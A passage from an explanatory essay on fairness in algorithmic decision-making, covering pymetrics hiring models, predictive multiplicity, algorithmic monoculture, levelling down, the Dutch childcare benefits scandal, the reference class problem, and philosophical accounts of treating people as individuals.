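The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play online games. Fazelpour and Lipton note that the company described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for each job, pymetrics took game data from at least 50 people already doing the work and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. Such a model finds applicants who play like the current staff, but those applicants may not be good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues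 didn't measure whether they would be.

The researchers did find that the parity was weaker than it looked. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.9, and American regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But in about one in ten positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

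Narayanan thinks that useless hiring tools harm people even when they are unbiased, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. Employers mostly use such tools for jobs like retail and call-centre work, so the burden falls on people with lower incomes. This complaint compares groups, but no metric computed from a single system would reveal the disparity.

A court that jailed people based on random flags would plainly wrong them, because it owes each defendant a good reason for taking away his freedom. It is less clear that an employer owes applicants a valid test. Narayanan suspects that many employers don't much care whether their hiring software works, since it is cheaper than interviews, which aren't very good at picking people either.

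### Deciding on irrelevant grounds

A model can also reject people for reasons that have nothing to do with the decision. Fazelpour and Lipton call this a noncomparative harm and show that trying to achieve parity can cause it.

Some methods forbid a model from using gender but require it to accept men and women at the same rate. The model can meet both conditions only by giving weight to something correlated with gender, such as hair length. Lipton and two colleagues tested such a method on real applications to a graduate programme in computer science. The model favoured subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those that more men choose, such as machine learning. This evened out the overall acceptance rates, but it lowered the chances of women who applied to study machine learning, a field already short of women.

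A system that does this satisfies demographic parity. It violates individual fairness if the people who defined similarity left subfield out, since two equally able applicants would then need similar chances. A rule against using particular inputs applies only to the inputs it lists.

As in the bookshelf test, an auditor can also change a detail that shouldn't matter in one application and see whether the score changes. This doesn't require a second applicant, but someone has to decide which details shouldn't matter. For example, a department with too few students of human-computer interaction might have a good reason to consider an applicant's subfield.

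Checking a model's validity can catch some irrelevant grounds for a decision but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose past data include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. A model trained on these data might refuse a new Jamila who would have repaid. If the pattern is a coincidence, it should disappear when the bank tests the model on new borrowers. But the name might keep predicting default because it is correlated with race, and then the model would pass the test while still basing its decision on Jamila's name.

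Fazelpour and Lipton make the same complaint about the judge in their example, who denies everyone parole. The complaint is easiest to make about public officials, whose duties the law specifies, and harder to make about a bank, because it is less clear what the bank owes Jamila.

### When equally good models disagree

Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel argue that the bank does not wrong Jamila merely by being arbitrary, as long as her name isn't standing in for race or something similar. A bank that turns away good customers for silly reasons makes less money, but in their view it doesn't owe it to the people it rejects to pursue profit efficiently.

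If they are wrong about this, many more people than Jamila have a complaint, because most prediction involves some arbitrariness. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

In the two-group example, the tool wrongly flags 10 people in group A and misses 10 reoffenders. A second tool could also make 10 mistakes of each kind, but on 20 different people. Every entry in the table and every group metric would be the same, but 40 of the 100 people in group A would get a different answer depending on which tool the court bought.

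To measure this, researchers train a set of models and compare their predictions for each person. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) introduced a measure called self-consistency, which is the chance that two models picked at random agree about someone. Suppose there are K models and r of them are wrong about a particular person. Each wrong model disagrees with each right one, so

self-consistency = 1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1)/2]

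where the denominator is the number of pairs. With ten models, there are 45 pairs. If one model is wrong about someone, nine pairs disagree and self-consistency is 80%. If five are wrong, 25 pairs disagree and it falls to 44%, so the prediction for that person is little better than a coin toss between models.

Singh and Castillo applied the measure to Catalan prisoners. They built 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. On average, two of these models gave the same prediction for 91% of people. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and for the remaining roughly 30%, the prediction depended on the choice of model.

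The models disagreed less than they might have. If 78 models were each wrong about a third of people, and their mistakes were spread as evenly as possible, two of them would agree only 55% of the time. Studies of other data, including the COMPAS data, have often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because they had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score for making progress in rehabilitation.

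Most of the disagreement was about people close to the cut-off. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier evidence of the same pattern, and evidence that the variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. So a model can have equal error rates across groups while its predictions are more arbitrary for one of them. In Catalonia, however, agreement was high in every group that Singh and Castillo checked.

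Medicine has the same problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that a patient's diagnosis could depend on the random number that developers use to start training. The more accurate the models are, the fewer patients they can disagree on, since two models that are both right about a patient must agree. But a patient can't learn from a model's accuracy alone whether an equally good model would have given him a different diagnosis.

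A yes-or-no comparison can hide further variation in the scores. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also looks at the range of probabilities that different models give one person. If a borrower's estimated risk ranges from 20% to 80% across models, the bank doesn't know much about her. Checking for disagreement doesn't require a huge number of models. In one experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set gave nearly the same estimate of disagreement as a set of about two million.

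Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models gives him, on the principle that defendants should get the benefit of the doubt. Their ordinary models, which weren't designed to narrow the gaps between groups, wrongly flagged 43% of non-reoffenders and missed 17% of reoffenders. The lowest-score policy wrongly flagged 28% of non-reoffenders and missed 31% of reoffenders. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71% because most people don't reoffend, but the policy would release more people who do.

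Giving people the benefit of the doubt suits parole decisions better than hiring. A parole board can do this for every prisoner whose case is uncertain, but an employer with one vacancy can't hire every applicant whose case is uncertain. Other researchers have suggested choosing a model at random for each person, although Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike this.

When a person makes the final decision, they may ignore or correct the score. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers have seldom checked whether disagreement between models leads to different decisions in practice.

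### Rejected by every employer

Creel and Hellman think that arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when every institution repeats them. If one bank refuses Jamila a loan because of her name, she can go to another, but if every bank uses the same tool, she can't borrow at all. The same thing can happen with different tools if their developers trained them on the same data.

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in every group. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same tool, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rates are the same in both cases, so auditing a single employer could not reveal the difference.

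*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. If so, his rejections weren't arbitrary in the way Jamila's was, and he could complain of disability discrimination. But an audit by race and sex would probably have missed it.

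Creel bases her objection to such systems on contractualism, the view that a social arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. People shut out by every employer could reasonably reject a shared tool if a cheap alternative would reduce this kind of exclusion rather than just shift it to other people.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues looked for systemic exclusion among 3.4 million people who applied through pymetrics to 156 employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate was 42%. Even if each position had rejected half its applicants, independently of the others, only about one person in a thousand would have been rejected from all ten.

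But rejections would also cluster if some applicants were worse suited to the jobs. To show that the clustering was unusual, Bommasani and colleagues compared it with a study that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms, where repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fictional applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in appeal, so we would expect their results to cluster more even if every employer used its own method.

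A simulation helps separate the two explanations. The researchers used 495 pymetrics models to score 939 applicants, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. So nobody was unsuitable for every job, at least in the models' terms. But people apply for only some jobs. When the simulated applicants chose among jobs connected to the ones they had really applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

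*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that screen CVs with language models. Exclusion was highest when all the firms used the same model. Using different models from one company led to only slightly more exclusion than picking models at random, so variety helped even within one company's products. The simulation didn't account for whether an applicant was right for the job.

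To detect systemic exclusion, researchers have to track the same people across institutions. The simplest measure is the share of qualified people whom every institution rejects, which can be calculated without comparing groups. It requires records that employers rarely share with each other and a way to tell who is qualified, which again depends on validity.

### Levelling down

In the cases so far, a system satisfies a comparative fairness metric but does something else wrong. Sometimes the attempt to satisfy the metric causes the harm.

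In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit raised a problem for people who think equality is good in itself. If they are right, making the better-off as badly off as everyone else improves a situation in one respect, even if nobody gains. Weber's *Should Desert Replace Equality?* explains that critics reject this because they hold that a situation can be better in some way only if someone is better off in some way. A city that abolished public housing would make access to it equal, but it is hard to see what would be good about that.

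Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many methods for making software fair reduce gaps between groups by making some people worse off. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can catch more of the missed cases by classifying borderline Black patients as high-risk, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. Beyond some point, reclassifying more Black patients would cause too many false alarms. The developers could then close the rest of the gap by classifying some borderline white patients as low-risk. This would help no Black patients, and some white patients would have cancers that nobody finds in time.

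Suppose there are 100 future cancer cases in each of two groups. The system detects 90 in group A and 70 in group B.

| | Detected in A | Detected in B | Gap | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| A lowered to match B | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Both moved to the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| At least 80 in each group | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |

The second row satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, although the system misses 20 more people with cancer and detects nobody new. The last row has the fewest missed cases, and group B does just as well as in the third row, but the system fails equal opportunity. If a report gave only the gap, the second row would rank above the last.

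Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why software tends to level down without anyone intending it. The usual methods select the most accurate model that satisfies parity. Changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such predictions. Raising one group and lowering the other is therefore usually the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy. Raising only the worse-off group reduces accuracy more because it means changing higher-confidence predictions.

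They ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both cases, the code achieved parity partly by worsening results for the group that had been doing better. Another study they cite found that most fairness methods for image recognition lowered the average detection rate in every group. Developers may not notice these declines, because standard reports combine the groups' results into a single measure of the gap between them.

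The levelling-down objection applies only to losses that help nobody. If a hospital can afford only 1,000 scans, giving more of them to group B means giving fewer to the better-off group A. This is not levelling down, because group A's loss makes group B's gain possible.

Larry Temkin defends equality by rejecting the premise that a situation can be better only if it is better for someone. He can say that the second row of the table is better than the first in one respect, its equality, and still much worse overall. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they wouldn't choose the second row either. The objection is therefore more damaging to a fairness metric than to most egalitarians, because a metric that measures only the gap between groups leaves out welfare.

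Others replace equality with priority for the worse off, which Weber calls prioritarianism. This seems to avoid the problem because taking something away from group A benefits nobody. Prioritarianism would favour the last row over the second, since both groups do better there. But Campbell Brown argues that it faces a version of the same objection.

Levelling down can also be a useful tactic. While Oregon's courts were considering same-sex marriage, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Deborah Brake, who defends the decision because it was temporary and meant to help same-sex couples get the right to marry. By contrast, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Neither Black nor white residents could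 then use the pools, but by closing them the city still told Black residents that it would rather have no pools than share them.

These justifications depend on what people are trying to achieve and how others understand it. Software that lowers a detection rate to close a gap serves no such purpose unless its developers can point to one.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints. Developers would require, for example, that the system detect at least 80% of cases in every group, as in the last row of the table. This is a noncomparative measure because a hospital can check each group separately. Lowering group A's rate can't help meet the requirement. The researchers tested the idea on a standard set of income data in which an ordinary model gave women fewer favourable predictions than men. They raised the women's rate to the men's without lowering the men's, but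 this reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did.

Someone still has to choose the minimum. A single minimum can also be too easy to meet, since a tool that flags 80% of people at random will detect about 80% of cases in every group. The hospital would therefore need a second minimum, such as one for the share of flags that are correct. Even then, both minimums would apply to averages and wouldn't guarantee any particular patient a careful diagnosis.

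### Accused without a hearing

Some systems also give people no way to point out a mistake. Narayanan writes that governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud on the basis of flawed data, without letting them appeal.

The best-known case is in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud in the 2010s. It often made families repay everything they had received because of small paperwork errors, a disproportionate penalty. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

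Narayanan uses the case as an example of missing procedural protections, but it also involved discrimination. One indicator in the tax authority's risk model was whether a parent had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax authority's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory.

Comparative metrics could have helped expose the discrimination. An auditor who compared the rates of false accusation among Dutch citizens and foreign nationals might have found a gap, and the authority could have closed it. But closing it by accusing more innocent Dutch citizens would have been levelling down. Even if the authority had removed nationality from the model, the innocent parents it still accused would have needed a way to clear their names.

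An auditor could assess whether people got a fair hearing by checking one accused parent's file for whether she saw the evidence, whether she could reply before the authority demanded the money, and whether someone with the power to drop the case read her reply. The number of successful appeals is a poor substitute, because it will also be zero at an agency that lets nobody appeal.

Hearings cost money because they require staff, and agencies often buy software to employ fewer staff. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. He thinks researchers still don't know how best to balance the savings from automation against the need for protections such as hearings.

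## Is it unfair to judge a person by how other people have behaved?

A hearing gives someone the chance to answer for what she did. A high risk score is harder for a defendant to answer, because it largely summarizes what other people did after their arrests.

Critics of decision systems often confuse two ways of comparing people. ProPublica compared Black and white defendants to judge whether COMPAS was fair to them. COMPAS compares each defendant with earlier ones to predict what he will do. A court could remove every racial gap from its scores and still base them on other people's behaviour. It could also stop predicting and still jail one group more often than another. The objection to being judged by what others have done is therefore separate from the demand for parity between groups, and parity wouldn't resolve it.

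### What a 70% risk means

Suppose the police arrest Daniel for burglary. He is 22 and has had a steady job for a year. The court has records of 1,000 earlier burglary suspects, and the risk it assigns Daniel depends on which of them it counts as similar to him.

| Earlier suspects counted as similar | Number | Reoffended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Those under 25 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
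| Those in steady work | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Those under 25 and in steady work | 10 | 4 | 40% |

A tool that uses only age gives Daniel a risk of 70%, because seven in ten of the suspects under 25 reoffended. A tool that uses only work gives him 20%. Each figure correctly describes a group that Daniel belongs to, but neither describes Daniel himself the way his height does.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Kotsoglou (2022) discusses it in *The Specific Evidence Rule* as part of a wider debate about whether courts may rely on bare statistics.

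The 40% rate for the narrowest group, in the last row, is unreliable because that group has only ten people. We would see exactly four reoffenders out of ten about 15% of the time if the true rate were 25%, and about 16% of the time if it were 55%. If the court also matched Daniel's street, family and reasons for the burglary, he would probably be the only person in his group, leaving nobody else to count.

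Statistical models get round this by assuming that attributes combine in some regular way. A simple one works with odds, the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender. The odds are 2/3 for all the suspects, 7/3 for those under 25 and 1/4 for those in steady work. Being under 25 therefore multiplies the odds by 3.5, and steady work multiplies them by 0.375. If age and work are unrelated among reoffenders, and also among non-reoffenders, Daniel's odds are

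2/3 × 3.5 × 0.375 = 0.875

which is a risk of about 47%. This figure draws on all 1,000 records, but the assumption is doubtful, since young people are less likely to have steady jobs. More elaborate models can do without it, but someone still has to choose the model and the attributes.

Checking the scores against what people went on to do doesn't settle the choice either. The tool that looks only at age is calibrated, because 70% of the people it rates at 70% risk reoffend. But of the ten who also had steady jobs, only four did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general argument of this kind by Hu, who argues that a score won't be calibrated for every group people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate, so we can't say it means the same thing for everyone.

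Some people also find it harder than others to get into a better group. The same encyclopedia describes what Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Poor people who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble often lack the features that predict this, so they struggle to show that they differ from their neighbours. If Daniel's employer pays him in cash and keeps no records, the court may leave him in the 70% group.

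Even a good estimate leaves out why a person is at risk. Narayanan gives the example of two students who are likely to drop out of college, one because she is struggling with the work and the other because he plans to start a technology company. Extra tutoring would help the first student much more, though their risk scores may be the same.

### Does all judgement generalise?

A similar complaint comes up at work. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, describes an employer who hesitates to promote women because more women than men give up promising careers for family reasons. This seems unfair to an ambitious young woman who has never considered doing so. People often say the employer should treat her as an individual.

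Hinsch nevertheless thinks that profiling is a universal feature of human thought and not wrong in itself. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had defended a similar view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all judgement about people relies on generalisation.

Suppose the employer ignores the statistics about women and interviews her instead. She tells him that she intends to stay, and he believes her because people who speak so firmly about their plans usually mean it. She has also turned down two outside offers, and he knows that people who do that tend to be loyal. These facts are about her, but they help him predict what she will do only because of what he knows about other people. If he refused to generalise at all, he would learn nothing about her future from the interview.

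So "don't generalise" can't be the rule. But the woman could accept this and still object to the particular generalisation her employer used, because being a woman, unlike turning down those offers, was not her choice.

Fairness can also require ignoring differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Schauer's example of airport security, where all passengers must have their bags scanned, although some are much more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. Most people think this is fair, and would be more suspicious if staff searched only the passengers they considered risky.

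The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the ideal of treating people as individuals explains what is wrong with statistical discrimination. As Lever (2016) summarises his view in *Statistical Discrimination*, there is nothing obviously wrong with using statistics about a group when finer-grained evidence is unavailable or too hard to get, and when such a decision is wrong, some other feature of the treatment makes it wrong.

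Lever illustrates this with an employer who won't hire women of childbearing age because they may take maternity leave. From a feminist point of view, she says, the trouble is that women bear a penalty for their fertility although they generally get pregnant by having sex with men, not that the employer forgets that some women can't have children or don't want them. Her argument becomes stronger if we imagine that he can predict perfectly which women will have children and rejects only them. The policy would still be unjust, even though he would be judging each woman by her own future.

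Car insurance seems less objectionable to Lever. She sees nothing inherently wrong with charging inexperienced drivers more, as long as the prices don't keep young people from driving enough to become experienced. She is less sure about charging men more than women if men do more of the driving in difficult conditions.

Better information about each person doesn't always make a decision fairer. An insurer that records every journey knows more about its customers than one that asks only their age, but relatively few of the Americans in Kiviat's survey thought it fair to consider what time of day someone drives.

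Lever also warns that companies and governments now use statistics to justify inequalities that they might once have attributed to common sense or religion, and that many people can't follow even basic statistical claims. She thinks we should ask why statistics have this power to justify, and whether they should.

### Taking people's choices into account

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson offers a version of the ideal that allows generalisation. He set it out in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) and applied it to American constitutional law in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020).

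Eidelson argues that autonomy makes someone an individual in the sense that deserves respect. By autonomy he means the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to shape one's own life and character by making choices. He argues that physical separateness isn't enough, since rocks are separate too and nobody owes them individual treatment. It isn't necessary either, because conjoined twins share a body and still count as two individuals.

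Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual means meeting two conditions. The character condition requires us to give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy. The agency condition requires our predictions about her to allow that she could choose differently in future. Eidelson compares someone who ignores a person's choices to a critic who assesses a work of art without considering anything the artist did to the raw materials.

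In one of his examples, a man applies to become a lawyer, and the authorities reject him for his criminal record despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. They may be right that people with such records are often unreliable, but they haven't taken seriously what he has made of himself since.

His complaint is noncomparative because it doesn't depend on how the authorities treated the other applicants, even though they based their prediction on how other people behaved. If they turned down everyone with a record without reading the files, each reformed applicant could make the same complaint.

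The account allows the use of any true and relevant information, including a person's race. Eidelson thinks that ignoring race can make it harder to see someone as an individual. For example, a graduate school might take an applicant's close relationships with professors as a sign of intellectual curiosity. But professors are more likely to respond to white men who approach them, so the school will overestimate white men's curiosity and underestimate other applicants' unless it corrects for this.

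In Daniel's case, the character condition rules out the tool that looks only at age if the court could easily have found out about his job. It doesn't rule out a model that uses both. A predicted 70% risk of reoffending also doesn't violate the agency condition just because it is a prediction, since it is compatible with him not reoffending.

It is harder to say which facts count as choices. Holding down a job for a year takes effort, but it also requires an employer willing to hire you. Eidelson recognises that people with few options may be unable to shape their own lives, and says his account is compatible with several fuller theories of autonomy. He also limits the duty to evidence that is reasonably available, which leaves open how much a busy court or bank has to find out.

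### What people deserve and what they will do

A court could consider every choice Daniel has made and use those choices only to predict what he will do next. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood discussed the objection to this in *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979). What a person deserves depends on what he has already done, so a court that acts on a prediction may burden him because of something he hasn't done.

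A fact that raises a person's predicted risk of reoffending can also make him less to blame for his crime. Suppose two men with the same criminal record commit identical burglaries, and one of them had parents who neglected him. If neglected children more often become repeat offenders, his childhood raises his predicted risk. But his lawyer would mention the neglect to argue that he is less to blame. A judge who adds a year to his sentence because of his predicted risk would be punishing him more for something that makes him less culpable.

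Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, reports that the factors that can raise an offender's score in tools now in use include parental neglect, experience of domestic violence, financial stress, and crime among friends or family. She argues that punishment should respond to how we behave when we have real options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them, and that this is a strong reason to limit the factors a tool may use. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, makes a related complaint about the whole criminal process. He argues that criminal law is supposed to depend on what a defendant intended and believed, but risk tools treat the defendant as an object of prediction rather than an autonomous individual.

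Scholars disagree about how far this rules out prediction. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), Jorgensen argues that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the rule of law. This right permits statistical prediction if citizens can tell in advance which factors will count against them and can act to avoid them. If a person still bears an extra burden, it must bring them enough benefit to outweigh it.

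Sabera replies in *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025) that even factors people seem to control may depend on ones they don't. COMPAS includes questions about how often defendants feel discouraged and about their friends. People can choose their friends to some extent, but someone who grew up in a high-crime neighbourhood is more likely to have friends with arrest records.

Jorgensen would allow predictions for white-collar crimes such as fraud but not for burglary or homicide, where she thinks they are less accurate and more likely to reflect disadvantage. Sabera objects that fraudsters might then be treated more harshly than killers. This is a good objection if the predictions lengthen sentences, but weaker if they only lead to closer inspection of a company's accounts.

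Sabera goes further than Jorgensen and argues that courts and police shouldn't use risk scores to justify punishment or policing decisions at all. Sabera combines Eidelson's account with negative retributivism, the view that only the guilty may be punished, and never more than they deserve. Governments could still use algorithms to look for the causes of crime and decide, for example, where to spend money on education.

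This argument depends mostly on what offenders deserve, since Eidelson himself accepts statistical inferences. And negative retributivism sets only an upper limit on punishment. If Hurka is right that each crime deserves a range of sentences, a judge could use a risk score to choose within the range without punishing anyone more than they deserve. The objection would then be comparative, since equally guilty people would serve different sentences because of their scores.

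Bail is a harder case for opponents of prediction, because its official purpose isn't punishment. Societies quarantine people with dangerous infections without claiming that they deserve it. Sabera accepts preventive detention in rare cases where someone's own actions show that he poses a grave threat, and suggests that posing such a threat is a way of deserving detention. But an action such as buying weapons is threatening largely because of what we expect the person to do next, so this exception still relies partly on prediction.

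Calling detention preventive doesn't make it any less unpleasant, however. Narayanan cites a 2024 study by Anderson and colleagues, who compared people's experiences of jail before trial and prison after conviction. They concluded that pretrial detention is "inextricably punitive". If so, courts still face the question of whether defendants deserve to be detained.

The conflict between desert and prediction matters less for loans. A bank has to consider whether it will get its money back, and few people think good behaviour entitles someone to a loan he can't repay.

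### When a language model reads the letter

Daniel's record leaves out most of what he might say for himself. A language model can read his letter to the court, a transcript of his interview and his probation officer's notes without anyone first reducing them to a row in a table.

Some evidence suggests that such text helps with prediction. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to measure written exchanges among people in low-security correctional facilities. The facilities had few other data about these people, and those data were of little use in predicting who would reoffend, but the measures taken from the text were strong predictors.

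The study also found that residents influenced one another's behaviour. A resident's messages may therefore partly reflect the people he was forced to live with, so scoring him on his own words could still mean judging him by how others behave.

A language model may add little when it has no text to work from. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a model's general knowledge would help explain which defendants reoffended when the model was given only standard columns of data. The model's predictions explained nothing that the columns didn't already explain, and the columns, which included criminal history, predicted very little.

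Neither study examined how an excuse affects a model's predictions, and a model can predict well from a person's story without giving the excuse the weight it deserves. The borrower who missed three payments explained in her letter that she had been in hospital. If people who have been seriously ill often fall ill again, a model trained to predict missed payments should rate her a higher risk because of that explanation. A person who accepts her excuse thinks better of her because of it, much as the large landlords did with applicants who had medical debt.

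This suggests a way to test whether a model weighs a borrower's excuse or only predicts repayment. Researchers could give it pairs of letters that predict repayment equally well, only one of which contains a good excuse, and see whether it treats the two borrowers differently. A lender could also tell the model to judge how much each borrower was to blame instead of how likely she is to repay, and its answers might then match the moral difference between the borrowers quite closely.

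Some philosophers would say this still isn't weighing a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Eggert's argument that machines differ from people because they aren't bound by moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. If Eggert is right, a model could give every borrower the correct answer without appreciating why it was correct.

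Whether it is unfair to judge a person by how other people have behaved depends on what that person is owed. A borrower who wants only the right decision has no complaint if a model reliably makes it. But a defendant may also be owed an answer from someone who has a duty to listen to him and is responsible for the result, and a correct output doesn't provide that.

Human reviewers don't always judge a case on its own details either. Narayanan recounts how Viana Ferguson, a Facebook moderator, saw a photograph of a Black child posing with a white family, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". Ferguson understood at once that the post was racist, but couldn't persuade her manager to remove it because no rule covered the combination of picture and words. Judges have more freedom, but may use it badly. Albright found that judges were more likely to impose cash bail against a recommendation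 based on risk scores when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

Eidelson's and Jorgensen's accounts also conflict over the use of free text. What people write can show choices and commitments that aren't recorded in any column of data, so reading it may help a court meet the character condition. But Jorgensen requires that people be able to know what will count against them. A prisoner whose messages feed into a risk score can't easily tell which phrases will raise it, and if he finds out, he has a reason to stop writing honestly to his friends.

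## How do we decide which people are alike enough to compare?

Letters and messages give a court more facts about each defendant, but the court must still decide which facts make two defendants alike. Using a comparative metric requires the same decision, and some critics think researchers make it too quickly. Kiviat draws attention to what comparisons leave out, whereas these critics want researchers to make better comparisons.

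The rule "treat like cases alike" can't settle even the COMPAS dispute because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both sides could appeal to it. ProPublica compared defendants who later behaved the same way, while Northpointe compared defendants with the same rating.

### Where would a similarity measure come from?

Individual fairness makes the problem explicit, because nobody can apply it without a measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues didn't supply this measure, but they suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one, which should be public and open to revision.

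The details of the measure greatly affect how differently two people may be treated. Suppose a bank scores income and payment history from 0 to 1. Ann and Bob have the same income, but their payment histories differ by 0.4. Ann and Cara have the same payment history, but their incomes differ by 0.4. If payment history counts for three quarters of the distance and income for one quarter, Ann is 0.3 from Bob and 0.1 from Cara. With L = 1, her chance of a loan may differ from Bob's by up to 30 percentage points, but from Cara's by only 10. If the bank swaps the weights, the limits become 10 points for Bob and 30 for Cara.

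Some computer scientists have tried to derive the measure of similarity from people's judgments. In Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), a human arbiter answers questions about how alike a sample of people are, and software extends the answers to everyone else. The method assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases and knows the field well. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues ask which pairs of people should get the same treatment, then train a model to make few errors while respecting the answers. They tried this method on the COMPAS data, and it doesn't assume that people's judgments fit any single measure.

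These methods can reproduce what a panel thinks, but they can't show that the panel is right. The landlords who forgave medical debt but not credit card debt would probably rate two equally unlucky patients as very different. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022), in *Proceed with Caution*, agree with Schauer that people ascribe likeness to cases rather than discover it. If so, more data about applicants won't be enough to produce a measure of likeness.

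Group metrics also depend on a judgment about who is alike enough to compare. Counting men and women is easy, but researchers still have to decide which men to compare with which women.

### Is choosing mathematics part of being a man?

A study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Within departments, though, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into.

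Two imaginary departments can reproduce the overall figures:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to mathematics | 120 | 75 |
| Admitted to mathematics | 72 (60%) | 45 (60%) |
| Applied to history | 80 | 125 |
| Admitted to history | 16 (20%) | 25 (20%) |
| Admitted overall | 88 of 200 (44%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The gap between all the women and all the men is nine percentage points, but there is no gap when we compare only people who chose the same department.

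The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses such cases with causal diagrams. In his diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect of sex, we can imagine making everyone apply to mathematics and then changing only the sex on their forms. This assumes modularity, Pearl's term for being able to alter one causal path without changing the others.

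Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex can't be separated from its supposed effects. They compare it to being Catholic. Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. A researcher could still draw a causal arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and ask what would happen if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, with everything else about Catholicism unchanged. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if they all switched to Saturday services, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

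They think the same is true of sex as a social category. They write that "math is a male-y thing", meaning that more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. On their view, such patterns are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so a researcher who holds choice of department constant to isolate sex is removing part of it from the comparison.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is behaving irrationally and perhaps wrongly. But we wouldn't class this with sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become a different kind of wrong. They conclude that such steering is part of what makes a category a proper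 concern of anti-discrimination law.

Their argument also applies to software that isn't given anyone's sex. Suppose a hiring tool learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. If studying mathematics is part of what it is to be male, the tool still takes sex into account. That alone doesn't make the tool wrongful. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that we still need a moral theory to decide when acting on a social category is wrong, and an employer might have a good reason to want programmers who know mathematics.

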